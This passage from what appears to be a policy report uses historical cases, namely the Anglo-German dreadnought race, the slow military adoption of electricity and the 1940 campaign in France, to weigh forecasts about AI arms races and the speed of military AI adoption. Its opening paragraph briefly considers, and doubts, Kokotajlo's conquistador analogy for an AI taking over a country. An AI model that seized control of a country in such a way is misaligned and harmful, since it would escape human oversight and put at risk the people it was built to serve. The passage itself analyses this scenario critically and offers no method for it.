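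The conquistadors' experience is harder for an AI to match. Pizarro had a recent, successful conquest to imitate, while no AI has ever taken over a country. Kokotajlo recognizes this and suggests that superior intelligence might bring the same benefits, but the conquests provide no evidence that it would. Neither he nor Townsend thinks the Spaniards won by being more intelligent than the Aztecs, so Cortés lacked the advantage that matters most in arguments about advanced AI.

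## Case history: HMS Dreadnought and the naval race

The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War is a better guide than the Spanish conquests to what happens when one of two closely matched powers makes a sudden technical leap. Both countries could build modern battleships, and each followed the work in the other's shipyards. They knew each other's weapons well, whereas the Aztecs had never met anyone like Cortés.

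Germany began expanding its fleet in 1898. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran its naval office, wanted a fleet so strong that Britain could not destroy it without leaving itself open to France and Russia. He did not expect to beat the Royal Navy, but he hoped this risk would force Britain to make concessions. Britain's policy was to keep a navy at least as large as the next two combined. In December 1906 it commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so much better than its predecessors that people soon called all earlier battleships "pre-dreadnoughts".

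### What was new about the ship

A typical older battleship had four 12-inch guns and many smaller ones of several sizes. The smaller guns fired faster, which made them useful at short range. But gunnery officers were learning to fight at much greater distances, and in 1904 Russian and Japanese ships fired at each other from about 14,000 yards. At such a range, gunners watched where their shells splashed and corrected their aim. With several sizes of gun firing at once, they could not tell which splash came from which gun. Better torpedoes also made it dangerous to get close enough for the smaller guns to be effective.

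Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns, eight of which could fire to the same side. Its steam turbines drove it at 21 knots, about three knots faster than most older battleships, so its captain could often choose the range. The reference book Jane's Fighting Ships rated it equal to two or three ordinary battleships, although it was only about a fifth heavier than those British yards were building at the time.

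### The slow progress behind the leap

Charles Parsons invented the steam turbine in 1884. In 1897 he took a turbine-powered yacht, uninvited, through a royal review of the fleet at up to 34 knots. The navy then tried turbines in two destroyers, and shipping companies tried them in passenger ships. The admirals did not choose turbines for a battleship until 1905, 21 years after the invention.

Fire control, the work of getting many guns to hit a distant moving target, also developed gradually. On Dreadnought, sailors on the mast measured the distance to the enemy with an optical rangefinder, and a mechanical calculator allowed for the movement of both ships. Electrical instruments sent the results to the transmitting station, a room below deck, where the crew turned them into aiming instructions and sent these to the gun turrets.

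The early system was fragile. When the navy tested it in 1907 by firing at an old battleship, a single splinter cut all the wiring on the mast. Dreadnought's designers had also put the mast behind a funnel, so hot smoke blew over the men who had to watch the target.

The next big improvement was director firing. One sailor high in the ship aimed for all the turrets and fired all the guns together. The turret crews matched his aim by following electric pointers. The shells landed in a group, which made corrections easier, and the ship's rolling spread them less. The navy fitted a trial version in Dreadnought in 1909 but removed it, and the ship did not get a permanent one until about 1916. According to Ding and Dafoe, who draw on the naval historian Arthur Hezlet, every ship in the British battle fleet had a transmitting station by 1914, but only about half had director firing.

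Hezlet classed the electric firing of guns among the minor uses of electricity in warships. Ding and Dafoe answer that many such improvements add up, and Dreadnought's history supports them. Dockyard workers finished the ship in little more than a year, but eight years later half the fleet still lacked the equipment to make the best use of its guns.

### How Britain devalued its own fleet

At the end of 1906 Britain had about 50 battleships built since around 1890, and Germany had about 20. Britain had one dreadnought and Germany had none. Germany would have needed 30 more ships of the old type to close the overall gap, but only 12 dreadnoughts if each was worth two and a half older ships.

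British critics complained that the navy had thrown away its advantage. Admiral John Fisher, who led the Royal Navy and was the main force behind the ship, had a good defense, because other countries were about to build the same kind of ship. The Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti had published the idea in 1903, and the United States had begun designing such a ship in 1904. Japan had started a battleship with twelve planned 12-inch guns five months before Britain started Dreadnought, but a shortage meant it received only four of them. Britain's older battleships would have lost much of their value within a few years anyway, and Fisher could only decide whether Britain would be first.

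He also wanted to show that nobody could build as fast as Britain. The dockyard at Portsmouth stockpiled material in advance, used steel plates in a few standard sizes and made its men work 69 hours a week. It launched the ship four months after formally starting construction.

### The race from 1906 to 1914

Secrecy gave Britain little protection. Workers screened the site from view, but the German naval attaché had reported early in 1905 that a new kind of battleship was coming. By that autumn Tirpitz had decided to match it, without consulting the chancellor or the treasury. Germany laid down its first dreadnought, SMS Nassau, in July 1907 and commissioned it in October 1909, two years and ten months after Britain commissioned Dreadnought. Nassau had smaller guns than Dreadnought and still used piston engines. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal so that ships this large could move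 between the Baltic and the North Sea, and did not finish until the summer of 1914.

For most of its lead, Britain had just one battleship of the new type. The navy had delayed orders for more until it saw how the first performed, and the next three entered service in 1909. The American atomic monopoly also began with very few weapons. German leaders worried that Britain would use its lead to destroy their fleet in harbor, in an attack like the one on Copenhagen in 1807, but Britain did not try.

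The lead also made Britain complacent. In December 1907 the Admiralty proposed starting only one dreadnought and one armored cruiser the following year, partly because the government wanted the money for social programs. Then, in March 1908, Germany raised its own rate to four a year. By 1909 British officials feared that Germany was secretly building even faster. Their estimates were too high, but after a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait," the government agreed to eight ships. By Winston Churchill's account, the Admiralty had asked for six and the economists had offered four.

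Germany could not keep up. It was paying for both the largest army and the second-largest navy in Europe, and its national debt had doubled between 1900 and 1908. From 1912 it largely gave up the dreadnought race.

| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Older battleships, end of 1906 | about 50 | about 20 |
| Dreadnoughts, end of 1906 | 1 | 0 |
| Dreadnoughts, August 4, 1914 | 20 | 14 |
| Dreadnoughts at the Battle of Jutland, May 31, 1916 | 28 | 16 |

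Published counts for 1914 vary by a few ships, depending on whether they include those still on trials. The table leaves out battlecruisers, which had guns as large as a dreadnought's but thinner armor. In August 1914, Britain and its dominions had nine battlecruisers and Germany had four.

Britain's advantage over Germany fell from about 2.5 to 1 in pre-dreadnoughts to 1.4 to 1 in dreadnoughts. Dreadnought was not the only reason, because Germany had already passed a law in 1900 to double its fleet. Britain's money and shipyards later restored some of that advantage, which was 1.75 to 1 at Jutland.

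### What the fleets achieved

The two main fleets fought only one major battle, at Jutland. Britain lost 14 ships and more than 6,000 men, while Germany lost 11 ships and about 2,500 men. Neither side lost a dreadnought battleship. The German fleet then went home and the British blockade of Germany continued, so the battle did little to change the war.

Dreadnought missed Jutland because it was being refitted. By then newer battleships had long outclassed it, and in July 1916 the navy sent it to join a squadron of pre-dreadnoughts guarding the Thames. Its only notable success in the war had been to ram and sink a German submarine.

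Submarines threatened Britain far more than the German battle fleet did. The British dreadnoughts were still useful, because Britain got more than half of its calories from overseas and a German fleet in control of the sea could have starved it. Britain's larger fleet prevented that, but it could not make Germany surrender.

### How writers on AI use the case

Few writers have applied the naval race to AI in any detail. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) mentions it in an appendix as "a classic case study" of how technology affects international relations, and says that dreadnoughts sparked an arms race. That is slightly misleading, since the race had begun eight years before Dreadnought appeared. Other recent work applies the case to navies or to great-power rivalry in general. For example, *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States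 Navy* (Bellin, 2023) compares the race to the competition between the American and Chinese fleets.

Prasad and Welch make the most direct use of the naval race in *AI Race*, a guest article for ChinaTalk. They distinguish a definite race, which has a finish line and a permanent winner, from an indefinite one, in which each side must continually try to stay ahead. They consider both the naval race and the AI race indefinite. They argue that the United States should keep its lead because, if China caught up in AI but expected to fall behind again, its leaders might feel that they had to attack Taiwan now or never.

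The history supports the first half of this argument better than the second. Neither Britain nor Germany ever won the race for good. But Britain's effort to stay ahead helped persuade German leaders that their enemies were encircling them, so a policy of permanent superiority was also dangerous. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's editor, adds in a note to the article that the two sides were competing over the wrong thing, because navies before 1914 had invested too little in submarines.

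Comparisons with nuclear weapons are much more common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of that literature, finds that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has many uses besides weapons. They do accept that this competition could include an arms race in military AI. The dreadnought case fits that narrower contest best.

### The lead that the case predicts

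A forecaster who used only this case would expect a technological leap between near-equal rivals to erase much of the leader's existing advantage, give the first country to make it a lead of about three years, and then favor whichever side could build more. This is very different from the claim that the first country to reach superintelligence wins outright. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar view without the naval comparison. He expects AGI to bring military advantages, but thinks they are easy to overstate and that being first matters less than it seems.

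The prediction depends on rivals being able to copy the advance. Tirpitz could order a dreadnought because Germany already had the steelworks, gun factories and engineers. Money was the main obstacle. The organizational problem described in adoption-capacity theory hardly arose, because a dreadnought was still a battleship and did not threaten admirals' careers.

### The older fleet in AI

The closest military counterpart to the pre-dreadnoughts may be today's expensive ships and aircraft. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz observes that modern armed forces have preferred small numbers of very good weapons since the Second World War. Swarms of cheap machines, coordinated by AI, could make those weapons vulnerable and restore the importance of quantity. The United States has the most to lose because it has more large aircraft carriers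 than any other country. If it were the first to perfect a swarm that could sink a carrier, it would show China how to do the same.

Fisher's defense would apply here too. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that current wars are already spreading AI-enabled weapons to other states and to armed groups, so American restraint might not protect the carriers for long.

But AI can also improve old equipment. Horowitz points out that an autonomous Reaper drone would differ from a remotely piloted one in its software and look the same from the outside. Converting a pre-dreadnought into a dreadnought would have cost more than such an upgrade. He expects that the best use of AI in the near to medium term may be to improve existing weapons. If so, a breakthrough would make the largest existing force more valuable instead of obsolete.

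In the contest between AI developers, the previous generation of models would correspond to Britain's older battleships. A better model quickly makes the previous ones less valuable, but the leading developer loses little because it can train and run the next generation on the same chips. Only a change that made the chips obsolete would resemble what HMS Dreadnought did to Britain's existing fleet in 1906.

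### Shipyards, chips and drones

The equivalent of shipyard capacity depends on what the two sides are racing to build. For AI models, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, gives a useful list of physical limits, although he prefers nuclear parallels to naval ones. The list includes factories for the most advanced chips, the lithography machines those factories need, electricity, and skilled workers, from a few hundred elite engineers to the electricians who build data centers. He also includes capital markets' ability to finance up to $9 trillion of investment in five years. The United States is strong in chips and capital.

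The United States is weaker in producing ships and drones. Wirtz, in *The Surface Navy in an AI World* (2026), writes that American shipyards cannot build more than a few ships at a time. The navy had recently canceled a new class of frigates, with two under construction, after the price of each approached that of a destroyer. A 2026 assessment by the research organization RAND, cited in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggests that cheaper autonomous weapons may favor industrial powers that can make them in large numbers, although sophisticated weapons will still have a role.

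A country could therefore lead in AI and still lose the race to build the weapons AI makes possible. Suppose the United States perfected software for drone swarms two years before China and made 100,000 suitable drones a year. It would have 200,000 when China caught up. If China then made 500,000 a year, its force would be larger after six months.

This example assumes that the software doesn't speed up American production, just as Dreadnought didn't speed up British dockyards. If robot factories of the kind Aschenbrenner expects greatly increased American output within those two years, China might never catch up, and the naval race would be a poor analogy.

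## Comparative history: electricity in the armed forces

Electricity eventually sped up almost every factory in the industrial world, whereas HMS Dreadnought did not speed up even the dockyard that built it. Armed forces also used electricity to light harbors, send orders, aim guns and detect aircraft. Few scholars have studied these uses together. Ding and Dafoe point out that a systematic review of 60 military innovations, taken from 73 books and articles, does not mention electricity.

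*Engines of Power* was written to fill this gap. It argues that a general-purpose technology changes military power through many improvements, most of them modest, in many branches of the armed forces. The technology also makes civilian industry more productive, so the country can produce more and better equipment. Both effects take decades. The armed forces that gain most are those with close links to a strong civilian industry in the technology, because civilians have many more uses for it and make most of the improvements to it.

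The part about industry draws on a study by the political scientist Michael Beckley. He examined hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987 and found that states with more productive economies tended to fight more effectively.

Ding and Dafoe also argue that the effects of such a technology are unusually hard to predict. Even experts could not foresee most of electricity's uses, which made its effects harder to predict than the atomic bomb's effects on strategy, though nobody could foresee all of those either.

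### Forty years in the factories

The theory's timing comes from economic history. Industry got its first usable dynamos, which generate electric current, in the 1870s, and the light bulb followed in 1879. Yet only 3 percent of American homes had electric light around 1900, according to figures from the economic historian Paul David cited in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Electric motors supplied just under 5 percent of the horsepower in American factories in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919, figures that Ding and Dafoe take from *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), Devine's history of how factories gave up steam. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) puts electricity's share at 10 percent in 1900 and 80 percent in 1930.

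Most of the economic gain came at the end of this period. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, calculate that American manufacturers' output relative to the labor and capital they used grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

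The delay arose partly because factory owners had steam-powered plants that still worked, and few would scrap them to save on fuel. Many owners electrified only partly, using one motor to turn a shaft that drove a group of machines. Giving each machine its own motor brought the most benefit in a new building, which could be a single story with light walls because it no longer had to support heavy shafts. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and change one department without stopping the rest.

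Electricity also had to get cheaper. Its price fell substantially after about 1914 to 1917, as large regional power stations overtook factories' own generators. Labor became more expensive at about the same time, as World War I and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. Real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright think these two developments together, helped by high investment, caused the boom of the 1920s.

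This makes it harder to apply the delay to another technology. Electricity took forty years in a country that went through a world war, an immigration ban and an investment boom during that time. If power had been cheaper or labor more expensive in 1900, the boom might have come sooner.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about the size of the gain. Ding and Dafoe cite a 2014 comparison of five industrial countries that questioned whether electricity raised productivity in general, though newer patent-based research suggests that it did. German factories electrified about as fast as American ones but remained less productive because they used their electrical systems less efficiently.

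### What armed forces did with electricity

French troops used searchlights to reveal the Prussians besieging Paris in the war of 1870 to 1871. By 1898 every fort in New York harbor had dynamos to power searchlights. The American government bought 1,300 telephone sets for military use in 1905. Electric instruments also allowed dreadnoughts to fire accurately at long range.

Radio had the largest effects. In 1904 Russian operators jammed the signals of Japanese battleships, in the first demonstration of electronic warfare. During the First World War, Britain tracked German ships and submarines by listening to their radio traffic. The naval historian Arthur Hezlet reports an assessment that this was the most important single factor in defeating the German submarines. British codebreakers also read the Zimmermann telegram, a German offer of alliance to Mexico that helped bring the United States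 into the war.

Electricity's indirect effect, through industry, is harder to measure. Britain had 154 airplanes in August 1914, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year. Electric factories surely helped, but Britain had also moved much money and labor into aircraft. Ding and Dafoe do not separate these two causes, so the increase is weak evidence of electricity's effect.

The behavior of wartime governments is more persuasive. In the First World War, the American War Industries Board restricted civilian use of electricity in major industrial centers so that arms factories could have more. This strongly suggests that the supply of electricity was limiting production. In the Second World War, Allied planners at first ranked German power stations among their most important bombing targets, but then turned to other targets. The US Strategic Bombing Survey later judged that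 systematic attacks on the power stations would have crippled German war industry.

### How long adoption took

Ding and Dafoe trace two military uses of electricity, radio and the electric firing of guns, from the first invention to widespread use. Their dates give these delays:

| | Radio in fleets | Radio in air forces | Electric firing in navies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Heinrich Hertz demonstrates radio waves, 1888 | The same, 1888 | The Royal Navy introduces it, early 1870s |
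| First equipment | British fleet, 1900 | Some aircraft, 1916–1918 | Early 1870s |
| First use in war | Russo-Japanese War, 1904–1905 | First World War, very ineffective | First World War |
| Widespread use | Royal Navy, 1914 | German air force, 1938 | Half the British battle fleet, 1914 |
| Total delay | 26 years | 50 years | About 40 years |

Another case comes from armies, the electrically powered minigun, which the United States bought in large numbers during the Vietnam War. It is weak evidence about delay, even though it makes electric firing look about 80 years late, because the minigun was a new weapon rather than a late copy of what navies had done.

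Part of the delay came from people who stood to lose from the change. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully. A captain at sea had always been master of his ship, but radio let officials on land give him orders, and senior officers saw it as a direct threat to their authority. According to one scholar whom Ding and Dafoe quote, it took the First World War, several acts of Congress and executive orders from President Wilson to complete the integration.

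Even some officers who favored electricity were slow to see the value of radio. Bradley Fiske invented more than 130 electrical and mechanical devices and led the effort to electrify the US Navy, but in 1904 he wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Since Fiske also misjudged radio, the navy's delay in adopting it can't have been due only to captains protecting their power.

Armed forces were also short of people who could install and repair the equipment. Before the First World War, the US Army paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. Fiske proposed a corps of military electricians in 1890. Eight years later, during the war with Spain, a vice president of General Electric formed one from about a thousand volunteers. Britain waited until 1942 to set up a separate corps for electrical and mechanical repairs, which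 had 158,000 members by May 1945.

Civilian industry also set the technical standards. American coastal forts ran on direct current while the power companies were moving to alternating current. Running separate systems became increasingly expensive, and the army eventually accepted the civilian standard.

The use of electricity on warships grew greatly between the 1880s and 1960. In the 1880s, a first-class British ship had three dynamos, each supplying 200 amps at 80 volts, for a total of 48 kilowatts. After the Second World War, a single shipboard generator could produce 1,000 kilowatts. By 1960, electrical equipment made up 30 percent of the cost of a British warship.

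### The death rays that never came

Meanwhile, many people expected electricity itself to become a weapon. In 1889 the *Electrical Review* described imaginary machines that would deliver shocks "of infinite variety" on the battlefield. Richard Gatling, who invented the Gatling gun, thought wars would end once somebody built an electrical weapon that could wipe out an army in an instant. In 1911 a writer in *Technical World* described war in 1950, when invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores and guns would be as obsolete as bows.

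The idea of a death ray persisted into the 1930s, when rumors reached Britain that Germany had one. The Air Ministry asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt whether radio waves could be used this way. He thought it unlikely and said he was working on the more promising problem of detecting things by radio. That work led to radar, which helped Britain direct its fighters in the Battle of Britain in 1940. The American wartime research office later spent $128 million of its $457 million budget on radar and ways to defeat it, more than on anything else.

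Ding and Dafoe think people are making the same mistake about AI. They argue that policymakers and scholars pay too much attention to autonomous weapons, perhaps because of films about killer robots, and that AI will matter more in communications, intelligence, supply and helping commanders decide.

The failed forecasts are good evidence that people can wrongly expect a general-purpose technology to produce a single war-winning weapon. They don't show how common the mistake was, because nobody has counted the forecasts that came true. Fiske, for example, was broadly right when he predicted in 1886 that every warship and fort would soon have a complete electrical system to run its lights, searchlights and motors.

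The *Technical World* forecast was also less foolish than it sounds. By 1950 a single weapon could destroy a city. It worked by nuclear fission, but the uranium plants at Oak Ridge needed enormous amounts of electricity. A general-purpose technology can help create a sudden advantage even when it isn't a weapon itself. Hendrycks and colleagues expect something similar of superintelligence, so the history of electricity doesn't count against their view as much as the death rays might suggest.

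### Britain, Russia and the submarine

To test the claim that civilian industry decides who benefits, Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia. Both were great powers in 1914, and many people thought Russia's military strength was growing fast. But Russia had a weak electrical industry. Its electricity production per person took until 1930 to reach Britain's 1910 level.

The consequences were clearest at the Battle of Tannenberg in August 1914, where Germany destroyed a Russian army and took about 100,000 prisoners. One of the two main Russian armies in the campaign had 25 telephones and a handful of manual Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the equipment and knowledge to encrypt their radio messages properly, so the Germans could read detailed marching orders. A former chief signal officer of the US Army in the Mediterranean and a military historian wrote that the defeat "was largely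 due to an almost total lack of signal communication".

The Russian military paid for electrical research, trained scientists, subsidized manufacturers and gathered news of foreign inventions. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from its mine school. But Russia had few other groups of people as skilled as those at the school. It had no leading electrical company and imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers. When the First World War cut off those imports, Russian factories could not replace them.

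British forces could draw on many more civilians. Ding and Dafoe examined the files of more than 8,000 men who appealed against conscription in Middlesex between 1916 and 1918. Among those who said their civilian work was more useful to the country, electrical workers made up a much larger share than workers in chemicals, steel or submarines.

Russia's trouble with electricity might have had other causes. Russia was poorer than Britain, so its army may have been short of everything, not just telephones, and its officers may have disliked new things of any kind. To test these explanations, Ding and Dafoe needed a technology from the same period that was not general-purpose. If poverty or conservative officers explained Russia's trouble with electricity, Russia should have had similar trouble with this technology.

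They chose the submarine, a new technology that changed naval warfare and whose military uses were almost entirely attacking ships and scouting. It also spread quickly. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial submarine fleet.

Russia did fairly well with submarines, trailing Britain by much less than it did in electricity. It had 18 before the war, and its best classes were as good as foreign ones. In 1912 it launched the first submarine that could lay mines. British submarines sank 15 merchant vessels in the Baltic, and one class of Russian submarine sank eight there in 1916 and 1917. In the Black Sea, Russian submarines sank or captured 25 ships.

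The comparison is clever and makes it hard to blame everything on backward officers, but it does less to rule out poverty. A government can concentrate its best engineers and sailors on 18 submarines, but it can't do that for the communications of an army of millions. Ruling out poverty would require a comparison with a technology that was not general-purpose but that Russia needed in huge quantities. Rifles and artillery shells fit that description, and Russia ran badly short of both in 1915. Its weakness may have been in making large numbers of anything modern, not just electrical equipment.

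Even on that reading, Russia could match the leaders in a few narrow applications of electricity long before it could equip its whole army. A country with a small AI industry might likewise produce an excellent drone or hacking tool and still be unable to use AI throughout its forces.

### Whether commercial technology narrows the gap

Defense analysts disagree about which countries this kind of technology helps. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz suggests that commercial AI could narrow the gap between armed forces because firms spread their technology abroad, rivals copy it for profit, and some developers publish their work, as Google did with its TensorFlow software in 2015. He compares this to the late nineteenth century, when several countries competed in steel, chemicals and electricity at once.

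Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, reaches a similar view from a broader theory that a technology's effect depends on its nature and on how far governments drive the innovation. In Ding and Dafoe's summary, he contrasts general-purpose technologies with prestige projects such as space programs, which are expensive to start and depend on governments. He expects general-purpose technologies to level the balance of power more because they are cheaper to enter and mostly private.

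Horowitz makes an exception for military AI that has no commercial equivalent. For example, a program that manages a battle at machine speed may have to work while an enemy jams and deceives it, and few companies need software that can do this.

Ding and Dafoe think both writers make adoption sound too easy. Searchlights and radio needed different skills and organizational changes, and each use of AI will have its own requirements. A country has to meet many such requirements to gain the full benefit. Ding and Dafoe expect the winners to be countries with many ordinary AI engineers who can adapt general models to particular military jobs, rather than countries with only a few star researchers.

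In their theory, the leading military power stays ahead provided it also has the strongest civilian industry and can make use of it. Their examples of weakness on these points are Russia, whose AI companies are of little importance, and China, whose armed forces have had weak links with civilian information technology firms.

Much of this disagreement arises because Horowitz and Drezner mostly consider how soon other countries can get a technology, while Ding and Dafoe consider how thoroughly they use it. A country can be early by the first measure and behind by the second. Russia was early to use radio jamming, in 1904, but ten years later it had only 25 telephones for an army. Which measure matters more depends on the war. If a cheap drone can sink an expensive ship, early access to one application might be enough. A long war between large armies would favor the country that had adopted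 the technology more widely.

The dispute continued after Ding extended the theory to whole economies in a 2024 book. In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Drezner found the book's history persuasive but objected that people can identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. He also thought that the lag was too long for any politician to plan around and that the theory left out politics. Ding replied that researchers can get an early indication by counting how many different kinds of patent mention a technology. He conceded that governments might find his answer hard to use, but thought that using it was their job.

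### The forecast for the 2050s

Ding and Dafoe apply electricity's timetable to AI. The current wave of AI began in the early 2010s with breakthroughs in deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems. If AI's slow period lasts about forty years, as electricity's did, it could continue until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe criticize Horowitz and other scholars who expected large military effects within ten or twenty years. They think these scholars mistook fast progress in the technology for fast adoption by armed forces.

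Forty years is the delay in American factories, however, and Ding and Dafoe themselves date the spread of electricity across most military uses to the Second World War. Other electrical delays, counted from 2012, give very different dates:

| Electrical delay | Length | Same delay counted from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Hertz's experiment to radio across the Royal Navy | 26 years | 2038 |
| Early dynamos and light bulbs to the factory boom of the 1920s | About 40 years | About 2052 |
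| Hertz's experiment to radio throughout the German air force | 50 years | 2062 |
| First industrial dynamos to wide military use around 1940 | About 70 years | About 2080 |

A range from 2038 to 2080 is too wide to plan with. It also covers only the date when use becomes widespread, and some important effects come earlier. Britain was using radio intelligence against submarines in 1914, about 25 years before the end of the military transition. If AI followed the same pattern, one application could affect a war in the 2030s while most of the armed forces still worked as before.

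The paper gives several reasons for caution about its forecast. It studies only one case. Some AI systems can act by themselves, which electricity never could, and military competition has changed since the nineteenth century. The paper also notes some evidence that each new general-purpose technology has taken less time than the last to raise productivity. That would bring the date forward, though the paper doesn't say by how much.

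Another problem is that they wrote before most people had used a single AI system that could write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. The journal accepted their article on December 2, 2022, two days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Such a system reaches its users over existing networks and computers, whereas a factory owner in 1890 often had to wait for a power station. The most advanced AI still needs new data centers, but an office or a headquarters can start using it without new wiring.

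In the roundtable on Ding's book, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked whether AI might be unique because it replaces workers quickly and so could drive its own spread. Ding did not address this in his published reply, but the question matters because his theory gives skilled people such a large role. The US Army could not hire enough electricians at $40 a month, and dynamos could not train more of them. If AI can do the work of the engineers who adapt AI to military jobs, a country might need far fewer of them, which would reduce one of the main causes of the delay.

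Rivalry between states might also speed up the adoption of military AI. *Technological Change and the International System* examined how states adopted technology over two hundred years and found that they did so faster when power was less concentrated in a few countries, because leaders who feared attack or coercion pushed new technology harder. But electricity took decades to spread even though Britain, Germany, France, Russia, the United States and Japan were all competing at the time. Competition between the United States and China would therefore shorten a forecast based on electricity only if it is more intense than the rivalry before 1914.

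### What a faster technology would leave undone

A rough calculation shows how much AI's help with its own adoption could matter. Suppose adoption takes 40 years in all, and that it consists of steps that follow one another. AI speeds up some steps and leaves the others alone. If *f* is the share of the 40 years that AI can speed up, and *s* is how many times faster those steps become, the new total is

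40 × (1 − *f*) + 40 × *f* ÷ *s* years.

If adoption would otherwise take 40 years and AI speeds up half the steps tenfold, the 20 years for those steps shrink to two. The other 20 years remain, so adoption takes 22 years. If AI speeds up nine tenths of the steps tenfold, 36 years shrink to 3.6 and four remain, for a total of 7.6 years.

With a hundredfold speed-up instead of a tenfold one, the 22 years become 20.2 and the 7.6 years become about 4.4. The totals don't fall further because the steps that AI can't speed up take most of the time.

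The dates also depend on when AI starts to help. On a forty-year schedule that started in 2012, 25 years would remain in 2027. If AI then sped up half of the remaining work tenfold, adoption would finish around 2041, or around 2032 if it sped up nine tenths of the work. These dates are illustrations, not forecasts, because the steps of adoption overlap in practice and nobody knows what share of the work AI would speed up.

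The history of electricity suggests that AI could probably help a great deal with designing equipment, writing instructions and supplying skills that armed forces can't hire. It would have less effect on owners who keep old equipment because it still works. Factories kept their steam engines for this reason, and navies keep warships for decades.

Delays caused by resistance from people with authority may be the hardest to shorten. If the US Navy's fifteen-year delay in adopting radio were the only part of a forty-year lag that AI could not shorten, a tenfold speed-up of everything else would still leave 17.5 years. But the Royal Navy equipped its fleet with radio in 1900, only a year after the US Navy could have begun. Two countries with equally good AI could therefore finish adopting it many years apart, and the first might be the one whose officers objected least.

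## Comparative history: the combustion engine and the computer

When two armies adopt the same technology at different speeds, the difference may go unnoticed until they fight. By May 1940, Germany and France had both spent more than twenty years working out how to use the combustion engine in war. Germany attacked on May 10, and France signed an armistice on June 22. In 1991 an American-led coalition, whose members had been adding electronics to their weapons since the Second World War, drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 100 hours of ground fighting.

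Defense analysts often compare AI to the combustion engine or the computer to argue that change will be slow. Both technologies did spread slowly. This section uses two wars to examine whether power must also shift slowly when a technology spreads slowly.

### From the first cars to the panzer divisions

Carl Benz patented his gasoline-powered car in 1886. Britain first sent tanks into battle thirty years later, in September 1916, and many of them broke down. But at Cambrai in November 1917, nearly 500 tanks broke the German line along a 12-kilometer front within hours. Krepinevich (1994) points out in *Cavalry to Computer* that this surprised the British commanders so much that they had no plan for exploiting the gap.

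France made the greatest use of the engine in the First World War. *A Clash of Military Cultures* (Corum, 1994) reports that it built 4,300 tanks, more than any other country, while Germany built 20. In 1918 the French army had about 100,000 motor vehicles on the Western Front, and the German army never had more than 40,000 in use. France was still ahead in the 1920s, when it had the world's largest air force and its factories made more than twice as many motor vehicles as Germany's.

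Germany overtook France in vehicle production in the 1930s. French output stayed at around 200,000 a year, while German output rose from 90,000 in the late 1920s to 304,000 in the late 1930s. This fits Ding and Dafoe's view that a strong civilian industry helps an army use a general-purpose technology. But industry can't be the whole explanation, because the United States had by far the largest motor industry in the world and its army changed very little.

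Brett Steele's *Military Reengineering Between the World Wars* (2005), a study for RAND, compares how armed forces responded to the combustion engine. The Italian, British and American armies bought tanks and trucks but kept fighting much as before. Britain and the United States experimented with armored units, but their senior commanders mostly rejected or misread the results. France reorganized around a doctrine that suited the previous war. Germany and the Soviet Union created independent tank divisions and developed new ways of fighting with them.

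### The six-week campaign

The German military historian Karl-Heinz Frieser counts about 2,400 German tanks in the campaign and more than 3,000 French ones, not counting those of France's allies. More than half of the German tanks were light models armed with machine guns or a 20-millimeter gun. By 1940, France had built 365 Char B heavy tanks, each with a 75-millimeter gun and a 47-millimeter gun.

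The two sides differed more in their radios. Every German tank had one, but only the heavy French tanks did. Between 1923 and 1939, France spent 0.15 percent of its military budget on communications equipment, and it prioritized fixed installations in the Maginot Line, its fortifications near the German border. German commanders could redirect their tanks while they were moving, but many French commanders had to use signal flags or messengers.

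Radios mattered less in the kind of battle France expected. Its doctrine, Methodical Battle, called for an advance in planned steps under central control, with as much artillery fire and as little risk to its conscripts as possible. France therefore spread many of its tanks among the infantry. Germany concentrated its tanks in ten panzer divisions, which also had motorized infantry, artillery and engineers. The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation* notes that these divisions were the main effort of the offensive. Seven of them drove through the Ardennes, wooded hills that French commanders thought unsuitable for a large armored attack. They crossed the river Meuse on May 13 and reached the Channel a week later, trapping the best Allied armies in Belgium.

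The panzer divisions were a small part of the German army, and infantry divisions on both sides still relied mainly on horses for transport. More than fifty years after Benz's patent, the engine was still spreading through both armies, but Germany could win with the few divisions that had fully adopted it. Comparing how widely the two armies used motor vehicles would not have revealed this advantage.

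However, Germany had a better air force than France, so the two rivals were not equally equipped. Corum estimates that the French air force was about three years behind the German one in developing and deploying planes. Most of its fighters and bombers were inferior, and in 1939 France had only one paved runway. Germany also sent more than 300 dive bombers to support its troops. France had good tanks but lagged badly in aircraft, another important use of the combustion engine, so organization explains only part of its defeat.

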